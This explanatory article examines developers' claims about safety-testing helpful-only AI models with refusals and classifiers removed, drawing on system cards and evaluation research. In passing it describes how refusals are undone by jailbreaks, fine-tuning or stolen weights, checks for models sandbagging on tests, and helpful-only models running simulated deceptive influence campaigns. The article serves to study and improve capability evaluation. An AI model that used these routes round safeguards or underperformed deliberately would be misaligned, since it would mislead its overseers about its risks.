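# Developers' claims that they safety-tested AI models with refusals and safeguards removed

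## What is a helpful-only model, and which other versions of a model can be tested?

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained to comply with requests but has not trained to refuse harmful ones. It is not normally available to the public. Developers build such versions mainly to measure dangerous capabilities, because when a model refuses a question about growing a virus, testers learn little about whether it could have answered. When a company releases a new model, it often publishes a report on the model's safety tests, called a system card. The company may state there that it ran some of the tests on a version without refusals or other safeguards.

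How much a reader can learn from a developer's claim that it tested a model without safeguards depends on which safeguards it removed. Developers add several safeguards to a commercial model at different stages, and removing one leaves the others in place.

### How a model comes to refuse

Development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) pretrained models at the AI company Anthropic on 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages and books. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. It is not yet an assistant, but it can imitate one if the prompt contains examples. The researchers put about 4,600 words of invented conversations with an AI before the user's question,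 and the model continued in the same style. The AI in those conversations never refused a dangerous request, yet models with this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. So a model that has had only pretraining may still not comply with every request.

Askell and colleagues also set the target for Anthropic's later training, an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness included politely refusing to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb. They saw that such refusals would sometimes conflict with helpfulness.

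A few months later, in April 2022, many of the same researchers trained for the two qualities with separate data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked paid crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and to pick the more helpful one. On these choices they trained a second network, a preference model, which gives every response a score r. The gap between two scores predicts which response people will prefer:

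P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, for instance, the predicted chance that a person would choose A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses, with a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Refusal training, which Anthropic calls harmlessness training, used the same method on different data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful responses and marked the more harmful of each pair, which the researchers treated as the worse response. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two sets conflicted so strongly that a preference model that had learned mainly one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Bai and colleagues therefore trained some assistants on a mixture and,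 for comparison, others on the helpfulness data alone. These comparison models were the forerunners of today's helpful-only variants. The researchers found the comparison models "far easier to red-team", meaning that attackers got harmful output from them with much less effort.

Refusing also proved easy to learn. To score well on a hostile prompt, a model only has to recognise the request as harmful and reply that it can't answer. Some early versions overdid it and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The larger models kept or improved their scores on most ordinary language tests after the full training. This is consistent with the idea that refusal training mostly changes when a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place, which is the reason for testing a version without refusal training.

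Developers no longer always teach a model to refuse in a separate training step that they could leave out. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced the human labels for harm with a short list of written principles, and aimed for an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for several goals at once, including refusal. In that case, the model is never at a stage where it is already helpful but does not yet refuse, so the developer has to make a helpful-only version specially.

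The last layer is outside the model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how this layer works for cybersecurity. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model, the classifier, then determines whether to block the flagged exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation, is also outside the weights. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site with the site's own system prompt.

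A developer can temporarily turn off a classifier or a system prompt for testing, but removing refusal training requires a different set of weights.

### The versions a developer can test

These layers give at least five versions that a developer might have in mind when it reports a test.

| Version | Refusal training | Classifiers | What a test of it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model behind its classifiers | Present | On | What an ordinary user can get |
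| Same weights without classifiers | Present | Off | What a user can get after slipping past the classifiers, or with an exemption from them |
| Helpful-only snapshot | Absent or reduced | Usually off | What the model could do at one point in training, if willing |
| Released model after anti-refusal training | Present, then overridden | Off | What someone who holds the weights could get by retraining the model to comply |
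| Model fine-tuned for a dangerous domain | Usually overridden | Off | What a skilled attacker with the weights could build |

A snapshot is a copy of the model from one point in training. A helpful-only version made from an early snapshot may lack abilities that the released model gained later. Anti-refusal training avoids this problem by starting from the finished weights and rewarding the model for complying with requests it would have refused, though the extra training can damage the model. Developers can also fine-tune a model to make it more capable in a dangerous domain. OpenAI calls its version of this "malicious fine-tuning."

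Developers and researchers often use just two terms for all five versions. Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, define a "pre-mitigation" model as one that has no safety mitigations and refuses nothing. A "post-mitigation" model has been through at least one intervention, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, further fine-tuning, or filtering of its inputs and outputs. The second term therefore covers both the public product and the same weights with every classifier off, though the difference would matter to a hacker.

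"Pre-mitigation" is a worse term. It suggests a point in time that, as the FAR.AI researchers warn, may not exist. The term could describe a helpful-only snapshot, which may predate the finished model, or a released model that was later trained not to refuse. A company that considers its classifiers to be the mitigation could even use it for weights with all their refusal training intact. On the strict definition, however, a helpful-only model that still refuses occasionally does not qualify.

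Less precise terms have caused the same confusion. Anthropic reported testing a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but Bowen and colleagues could not establish how often that version refused. Meta said some cybersecurity tests were run "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests.

### A hard case: Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public product, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted people and organisations and relaxes some of those blocks. In the system card's introduction, Anthropic says it tested Fable 5.1 in some cases and Mythos 5.1 in others, and describes Mythos 5.1 as a model that "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities".

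"No safeguards" can only mean no safeguards outside the weights, because the model plainly still had its refusal training. With the production safeguards off, Anthropic gave it 61 malicious requests as a coding agent, ten times each, and it refused 90.3% of the time. It refused 85.71% of the time across 112 harmful tasks when it had control of a computer. Even "no safeguards outside the weights" overstates what was removed, since the card's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards".

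The phrase is confusing because, one paragraph earlier, Anthropic uses almost the same words for a different model, a helpful-only version "which does not include any safeguards". The two models behaved very differently in one test, where the model has to run a covert political influence campaign for several simulated weeks on imitation social media with simulated users. The helpful-only version scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 on a voter-suppression scenario and 28.5 on one about stirring up social division. The fully trained model refused to take part. If Anthropic had run this test only on Mythos 5.1, the model with "no safeguards", it would have learned almost nothing about what the model can do.

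Leftover refusals affect some tests more than others. Anthropic tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, but did not use the helpful-only version. In one of these tests, the model built working exploits for a version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, so refusals cannot have lowered its score much. In biology, refusals could lower scores in expert red teaming and in automated tests of help with known weapons, so Anthropic took several of its results from the helpful-only version.

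Anthropic doesn't describe the helpful-only version consistently either. In the biology section it refers to an earlier snapshot "with harmlessness safeguards removed", and in the section on influence campaigns to a variant "with reduced harmlessness training". Neither passage makes clear whether these are the same model. "Reduced" may be more accurate, because the version used in biology still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. In introducing its summary of the catastrophic-risk findings, Anthropic also says that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, but two pages later it explains that some of the biology work used the earlier one.

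None of this looks like an attempt to mislead. A patient reader can work out from the individual sections roughly which version each test used, which is more than many developers offer. But the wording has persisted. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again referred to a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented another pair with one underlying model and two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new card, found no meaningful differences between the card's opening section and those of earlier cards.

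### Process claims and capability claims

"We tested a helpful-only version" is a process claim, which describes what the developer did. "The model falls below our threshold for biological weapons" is a capability claim, which describes what the model can or cannot do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. The two kinds of claim often appear in the same paragraph of a system card, but one being true does not establish the other.

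A clear account of how a model was tested doesn't always come with a firm conclusion about its capability, or vice versa. Anthropic describes its influence-campaign test fairly clearly: it used a helpful-only version, with eight attempts per scenario and a score out of 32. Yet it calls the result inconclusive. The scores fall in the range for its higher risk tier, but they are so close to the maximum that the test may no longer distinguish between levels of ability, and the targets were simulated people. Meta reported that it had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors from Llama 3.1, but gave hardly any account of its testing process. Bowen and colleagues objected that a reader cannot tell whether Meta tested the model before or after mitigations.

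Process claims and capability claims also need different evidence. A process claim is about what happened inside a company, so the evidence for it is training records, test logs and accounts from people who were there. A capability claim is about the model, which anyone with the right access could in principle test again. A developer can be honest about having tested a helpful-only version and still be wrong about the danger if that version was poorly made or the tests were too easy.

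A complete process claim would state six things. Anthropic's account of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1 is among the more detailed, so it is useful for judging how close current practice comes to that standard.

- **The version.** The developer should state which layers it took away: classifiers, refusal training or both. Anthropic does name a helpful-only version here.
- **The snapshot.** A reader needs to know at what point in training the developer took the copy, and how much training came afterwards. Anthropic describes it only as "earlier".
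- **The tests run on it.** Each score should carry the name of the version that earned it. Anthropic identifies the groups of tests for which it drew on the helpful-only version, but in the running text it reports the automated scores simply as those of Mythos 5.1.
- **The remaining refusal rate.** This should be a number, ideally for the same dangerous tasks as the test itself. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only version refused or underperformed "occasionally".
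- **Any fine-tuning.** Training a model to comply is different from training it to be good at the dangerous task, and a developer may have done either, both or neither. For the biology red teaming Anthropic lists extended thinking, web search and research tools, which help a model perform without changing its weights.
- **How closely it matches the released model.** Anthropic calls its snapshot "representative". A reader could check that word against scores for both versions on harmless tasks, where refusals play no part. By the standard of Bowen and colleagues, the version without mitigations should do at least about as well there as the released one.

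## Why can testing only the released model understate the worst case?

Most tests of dangerous ability count successes. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents gets no credit, the same as one that gets the chemistry wrong. A low score can therefore reflect missing knowledge, refusals, or a mix of the two.

People can get around a model's refusals, and Bowen and colleagues list several ways they do it. A user can write a prompt that tricks the model into complying (a jailbreak). Some developers sell a fine-tuning service that lets customers train their own copy of a closed model, and researchers have repeatedly used such services to undo refusals despite the developers' moderation. An intruder or a disloyal employee can steal the weights, and if the developer publishes them, anyone can download them.

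The argument also assumes that a model keeps its abilities once its refusals are removed. Bowen and colleagues tested this on five of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which they fine-tuned to comply. The fine-tuning reduced the models' refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, from between 69% and 99% to between 0% and 6%. Their scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry changed by no more than two percentage points.

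If these premises hold, a low score from a model that refuses does not show that the model is incapable, because it may have scored low only because its refusals worked during the test.

### The arithmetic of refusals

When a refusal counts as a failure, a model's score is the product of two quantities:

score = share of questions attempted × success rate on those attempted

Suppose a released model attempts 10% of the questions in a test and answers 60% of those correctly. Its overall score is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. Its helpful-only version attempts every question and would score 60% if it did equally well on the rest. If the developer's policy requires stronger protections at a score of 40%, the released model falls well below the threshold and the helpful-only version well above it, even though both have the same underlying knowledge.

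The 60% estimate assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. A model may refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, and if those are also the hardest, 60% is too high. The released model solved 6% of the questions and refused 90%, so from that result alone, its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 6% to 96%. If a developer publishes the score without the refusal rate, readers see only the bottom of that range and can't tell how much higher the score could have been.

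Bowen and colleagues also gave their Llama models 39 open-ended chemistry questions. Refusal rates fell from 46–84% to 3–21%, which should have raised accuracy, but accuracy rose for only one of the five models and fell for three. The researchers put little weight on these accuracy figures because their automated grader was inconsistent. It credited one model with 18% correct answers even though that model had refused 84% of the questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowledge survives the removal of refusals, but it does not show the rise in score that the formula predicts.

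Anthropic's influence-campaign test shows this more clearly. On voter suppression, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks later, and the median for its helpful-only version was six points higher. In July 2026, Anthropic had judged helpful-only Opus 5 to be well below the level needed to run such an operation autonomously. The fully trained versions of both models refused, so testing only those versions would have shown no change.

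### Why failing a test is weak evidence of inability

Developers can defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers hacking risks and distinguishes several claims that are easy to confuse. Inability means the system cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". Control means it cannot do it with the safeguards in place. Trustworthiness means it could do it but will reliably behave well.

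When a released model refuses the tasks in a test, the result is evidence that the model is controlled or trustworthy, not that it lacks the capability. Yet developers were relying primarily on arguments from inability, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Anthropic has since partly moved away from such arguments. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and relies on safeguards to keep that risk low. For novel weapons, it still argues that the model is not capable enough.

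To show that a model can't do a task, a developer needs an upper bound on its performance, a level that nobody will exceed with this model whatever they try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests provide only lower bounds, because a success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean only that the testers went about it badly. Their example is a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. A later project gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it succeeded 71% of the time with one attempt and every time with several.

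Testing a helpful-only version removes refusals as a cause of failure, but poor prompting, missing tools and too little computation can still lower the score. The result is therefore still only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, though often a much higher one than testing the released model gives.

To treat its test results as the worst case, a developer has to assume that its testers got at least as much out of the model as any attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could be true in principle for misuse, and testers' access to a model without safety training could help make it true. But testers keep that advantage only as long as attackers lack the weights. The assumption is also more plausible for amateurs than for a hostile state with its own specialists. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short.

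Attackers also have more time, and someone may invent a tool next year that makes today's model more dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for developers to show a large safety margin when they argue that a model is incapable of serious harm. Refusals can make that margin look larger than it is. The hypothetical model above scored 34 points below its threshold, and its refusals accounted for the whole gap.

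It is possible to put a number on how little a refusing model's failures prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a run of failures should change a reader's mind. Let q1 be the chance that one trial brings out the dangerous behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q0 the chance if it is not. After n independent trials with no success, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

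[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a dangerous model would solve 60% of the tasks it attempts (q1 = 0.6), and a safe one would solve none. If a helpful-only version fails ten tasks in a row, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by 0.4^10, which lowers them by a factor of about 9,500. If the released model attempts only a tenth of the tasks, q1 drops to 0.06, and ten failures multiply the odds by 0.94^10, or about 0.54, a reduction of a little under half. Even this overstates the reduction, because the formula assumes independent trials, and a model that refuses one question about a pathogen will probably refuse the next.

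Successfully producing a dangerous output is stronger evidence than failing to produce one. If a tester reproduces a dangerous output by a method that gives a false positive 1% of the time, then by Kaur's reasoning that success makes the odds that the model is capable 100 times higher. Dangerous results from a released model are therefore useful evidence, but reassuring results need further checking.

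### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues want companies to test and report on models both with and without mitigations. In their March 2025 survey of company reports, few companies had done so. They thought OpenAI's system card for o1 set a valuable precedent because it compared the two versions. Anthropic reported dangerous-capability results only for its low-refusal version. Google reported them only for the released version of Gemini 1.5, even though it let customers fine-tune the model with no restrictions on the training data. Google said the model refused more often than earlier ones but didn't give a refusal rate. The model card for DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators had also worked mostly with released versions, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

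The researchers' reason for wanting both results is that different combinations call for different decisions.

| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Not dangerous without mitigations** | Public access is probably safe, and so is publishing the weights | Release may still be safe, but the refusals need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous without mitigations** | Access through the company's servers may be safe if it guards the weights and limits fine-tuning | The company should improve its safeguards before any release |

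To illustrate this, they compared four leading models of the time. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions in the WMDP benchmark, which released models almost never refuse to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

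OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar accuracy, between 70% and 75%, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with half. Someone who tested only the released models would have judged o1 much less dangerous. That is fair for the released products, but someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would have got about as much chemistry knowledge from either model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but were less accurate, at 55% and 45%.

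These results are weak evidence because the test had only 39 questions, and choosing the right answer from a list is very different from making a weapon. The verdicts also depend on what accuracy counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 60%, o1 and GPT-4o are too capable to release without strong safeguards. If it is 80%, all four models are acceptable, and GPT-4o's readiness to comply is mainly a problem for its successors. The researchers chose both thresholds for illustration and did not offer the results as safety assessments.

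Testing one version of a model is arguably enough, because a safety case needs only one sound argument. A developer that has shown a model to be incapable of harm need not also show that it refuses harmful requests, and vice versa. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies also test to plan ahead. A company with a harmless model can find out whether its refusals work before it needs them, and a company with reliable refusals should know what is at stake if they fail. These are good reasons for a company to test both versions, but one sound argument seems to be enough for a reader judging a claim about a particular model, provided that the developer tested the version the argument is about. If the argument is that the model is incapable of harm, the developer needs to test a version without refusals.

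Because publishing exact scores could help attackers, the researchers ask companies, at a minimum, to state publicly whether each model crossed a threshold and to give the details to a government body confidentially.

### Danger before release

Testing only the released model also misses harms that happen before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised treating release as the start of risk. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared this approach to crash-testing cars. Crash tests make sense because a car that never leaves the factory endangers almost nobody, but a powerful AI model can do harm from inside the company. Outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended while the company is training or using it.

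Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end the risk from public release or internal use by withdrawing the model or no longer using it, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before a model goes into wide internal use, to forecast those abilities even earlier, and to secure the weights before training a stronger model. It still considers testing before release probably necessary.

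METR's essay is about when to test and doesn't call for helpful-only testing, but the two arguments complement each other. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the classifiers, and a model early in training may have no refusals to remove. Companies have started to cover the period before release in their reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on a review before internal deployment.

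Helpful-only versions add a risk of their own, because each is a ready-made dangerous model that somebody could steal. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend strict security and restricted access. The risk seems worth taking for a closed model, but a developer that claims to have built such a version should be asked how it was guarding it.

### When the version hardly matters

The released model is adequate for tests that rarely trigger refusals. Bowen and colleagues relied on this when they used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the four models knew. Anthropic took several of its biology results for Mythos 5.1 from the helpful-only version, but it used the final model for its automated tests concerning novel weapons. Those tasks include designing RNA sequences and predicting how altered virus shells will behave, and a legitimate biologist might ask for help with either.

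In such cases the released model may even be the better choice, because it has had all of its training. But a developer can't know in advance that a test will provoke no refusals, and how often models refuse varies from one to the next, so it has to count the refusals each time and publish the count. The tests that provoke the fewest refusals also tend to look least like an attack. A multiple-choice exam can show that a model knows some chemistry, but to find out whether it would be useful over weeks of work on a weapon, testers have to ask for that help, and a released model will usually refuse.

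### Does a helpful-only score exaggerate the risk?

A more serious objection is that nobody outside the company can use the helpful-only version. Customers of a closed model face refusals and classifiers, and may lose their accounts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also lists a programme that pays people to report flaws, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against weight theft. With these measures in place, it considers the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, though not negligible. Treating the helpful-only scores as a forecast of what customers will do would therefore greatly overstate the risk.

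*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations built on overly conservative choices risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. If every new model looks alarming with its safeguards off, people may stop paying attention to the results.

A helpful-only score measures the harmful capability that safeguards have to block. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This didn't rule out releasing the model with safeguards, but it showed how much depended on them. A low score from the released product would not have shown this. A developer also can't fully measure the safeguards by attacking its own product because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, jailbreaks keep evolving and no tester will find them all. Testing the protected product therefore gives only a lower bound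 on the harm.

Protections also vary between users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November 2026, it invited organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Testing only the public product gives little evidence of what a dishonest employee at one of those organisations could do with Mythos 5.2.

The objection therefore holds for one use of the score, which is estimating present harm from ordinary customers. To estimate that harm, developers should test the product as customers meet it, with every safeguard on. To assess the risk from jailbreaks, they need to attack the product to see how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and also test a helpful-only version to see what an attacker would gain.

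A helpful-only test is the right starting point for stolen weights, published weights, and insiders with access to the weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers on the company's servers and can train away its refusals. The test score may still be too low, because an attacker can also train the model to be better at the task. OpenAI did both kinds of training on its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst case.

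A helpful-only test is a poor fit for a model that might cause harm of its own accord. That risk depends partly on how the released model is inclined to behave, and the helpful-only version has had different training in that respect. Bowen and colleagues present their proposal mainly as a way to reduce misuse. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model might be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at drawing them out. The assumption that testers can outdo the attacker, already doubtful when the attacker is a hostile state, would then have even less support.

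## What have developers said they tested?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they tested helpful-only versions of their recent models, but only for some dangers. For others, they either tested a model that still refused or didn't say which version they used. Surveys from 2025 found that most other developers had published less.

### Anthropic on biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz's commentary shows that its system card again covers biology, hacking and influence campaigns. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes in some detail how Anthropic matches model versions to tests.

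Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger here. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower one, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

People who tested the model by hand generally used the helpful-only version. Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with it and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated any of its models a 4.

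In a second, defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic also ran automated tests. On two long tasks about obtaining a virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On a set of practical virology questions, many with images, it scored 0.58, while experts average 0.221. Anthropic does not say which of the scores for known weapons came from the helpful-only version.

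Anthropic ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final model, which did well. In one test, the model had to work out what an unexplained set of RNA measurements had in common and then design better sequences. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because people working with it found that it rarely produced new ideas and offered over-optimistic plans until somebody challenged them.

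The reassuring conclusion about novel weapons therefore depends heavily on sessions with the helpful-only version. Using that version was sensible, because if a model trained to comply offers few ideas, refusals are unlikely to be the reason. However, Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final one, which modestly lowers its confidence in the conclusion.

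Anthropic also had another model read a sample of test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The sample included helpful-only transcripts from the tests on known weapons and 300 Mythos 5.1 transcripts from the hacking tests. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One from the helpful-only version scored higher for strange behaviour because its output had turned into gibberish.

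Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a similar check on an earlier model. The check covered 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one, and the grader looked for refusals as well as sandbagging. Anthropic evidently can count how often a helpful-only version still refuses, though it gave no such number for Mythos 5.1.

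### Anthropic on hacking

Anthropic tested the final Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with its classifiers off. It says it did this because the underlying model's capability matters most for assessing risk, and because customers approved for cybersecurity work can use this version. It published no hacking scores for the public Fable 5.1 because the classifiers consistently blocked the model in these tests.

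The reason about approved customers is convincing, but a helpful-only version would be better for measuring underlying capability wherever the final model refuses. In one test, the model had to find an unknown flaw in open-source software and start building an attack on it. It made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, so it refused outright in at most 21.3%. In ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos 5.1 produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs. Refusals may not explain any of the other 188, but Anthropic doesn't give a count in its description of the test.

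The count would be useful because the verdict is partly reassuring. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking, where a model still depends on people to complete large operations. A model in the upper tier could run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to this. A model also seems more likely to refuse a request to carry out a complete attack than a request to exploit one known bug, so good scores on exploit tests don't show whether refusals would matter in tests of complete attacks.

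Refusals matter much less to Anthropic's judgement of whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic based that judgement mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, and ordinary engineering work includes little that a model would refuse.

### Anthropic on influence campaigns

Influence campaigns are the clearest case of a test that needs a helpful-only version, because the fully trained models refuse to take part. Anthropic again has two tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires a model to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

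In the test, the model creates accounts, posts messages and tracks their effect on several imitation social media platforms. The platforms ban some accounts and limit how fast the model can post, to see whether it can adapt. Anthropic runs each scenario at three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of fake personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. It publishes the median score at the hardest level. These are the results for the helpful-only versions of four models, out of 32:

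| Model | Discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting | Stirring up social division |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. Helpful-only Opus 5 scored only 2.5 points lower on social division, yet Anthropic had judged it "well below" the capability needed. Anthropic does not say where the Tier 2 range begins, so readers cannot check how such a small difference led to such different assessments. The six-point gap between the models on voting may explain it.

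Anthropic's two reasons for this are that the targets were simulated and that the scores were close to the maximum. Real people might be harder to manipulate than users played by Claude models, so the score could overstate the danger. But a score near the maximum is no reason to think the model is less capable than the score indicates.

Anthropic handled uncertainty about biology more cautiously than similar uncertainty about influence campaigns. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It left the question open for influence campaigns, while continuing to improve its protections and working on a more realistic test.

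Anthropic also doesn't say which snapshot it used to make the helpful-only version. It introduces this part of the card by saying that all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, which could be accurate if it made the helpful-only version from that snapshot.

Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 on this test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic specified which version it used for this test but not for its biology or hacking tests.

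### OpenAI's two ways of handling refusals

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, calls for testing a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the capability tests, and notes that this may require a separate variant. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. OpenAI regards the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

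The framework has two levels of biological capability. A model at the High level can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A model at the Critical level can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a separate set of biological tests for each level.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the nonprofit early access to an unreleased "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had neither refusals nor classifiers for biology. The description covers only biology, so the variant might still refuse to write malware. A company's statement that it tested a "helpful-only" model in one domain therefore doesn't establish that the same version would comply in another.

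OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes different test methods for the High and Critical levels. For the High level, OpenAI tested a model that still refused requests and counted every refusal as a correct answer. This gives the highest score the model could have reached without refusals.

| Test of practical biology | Level OpenAI treats as a warning sign | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as successes |
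|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment corrected the conclusion on one of the four tests, the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge. The model scored well below the warning level before the adjustment and well above it afterward, a difference equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions. If the model had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, which is still above the warning level.

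A refusal rate of that size is not negligible, so these tests do not meet the April 2025 standard as worded. OpenAI's method is a reasonable substitute when the aim is to classify a model. If the adjusted score is still too low, as it was for the published lab protocols, the model would have failed that test even without refusals. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High anyway.

The method is much less useful for tracking progress. Every refusal counts as a success, so a model's score can rise simply because its safety training improved. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to GPT-6 Astra refusing notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests.

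How refusals are counted also affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's virology questions. GPT-6 Astra scores 55.78% if a refusal counts as a failure and 63.11% if it counts as a success. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8% after excluding the questions it refused. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 is 58%, and may come from its helpful-only version. Mythos 5.1 therefore scores higher than Astra if Astra's refusals count as failures, but lower if they count as successes.

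At the Critical level, OpenAI did use a helpful-only version, because it had deliberately trained its models to refuse many of the relevant requests. On three new tests, it reported scores for both GPT-6 Astra and the helpful-only version, the comparison Bowen and colleagues had asked companies to publish.

| Test of biological design | Level OpenAI treats as a warning sign | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
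|---|---|---|---|
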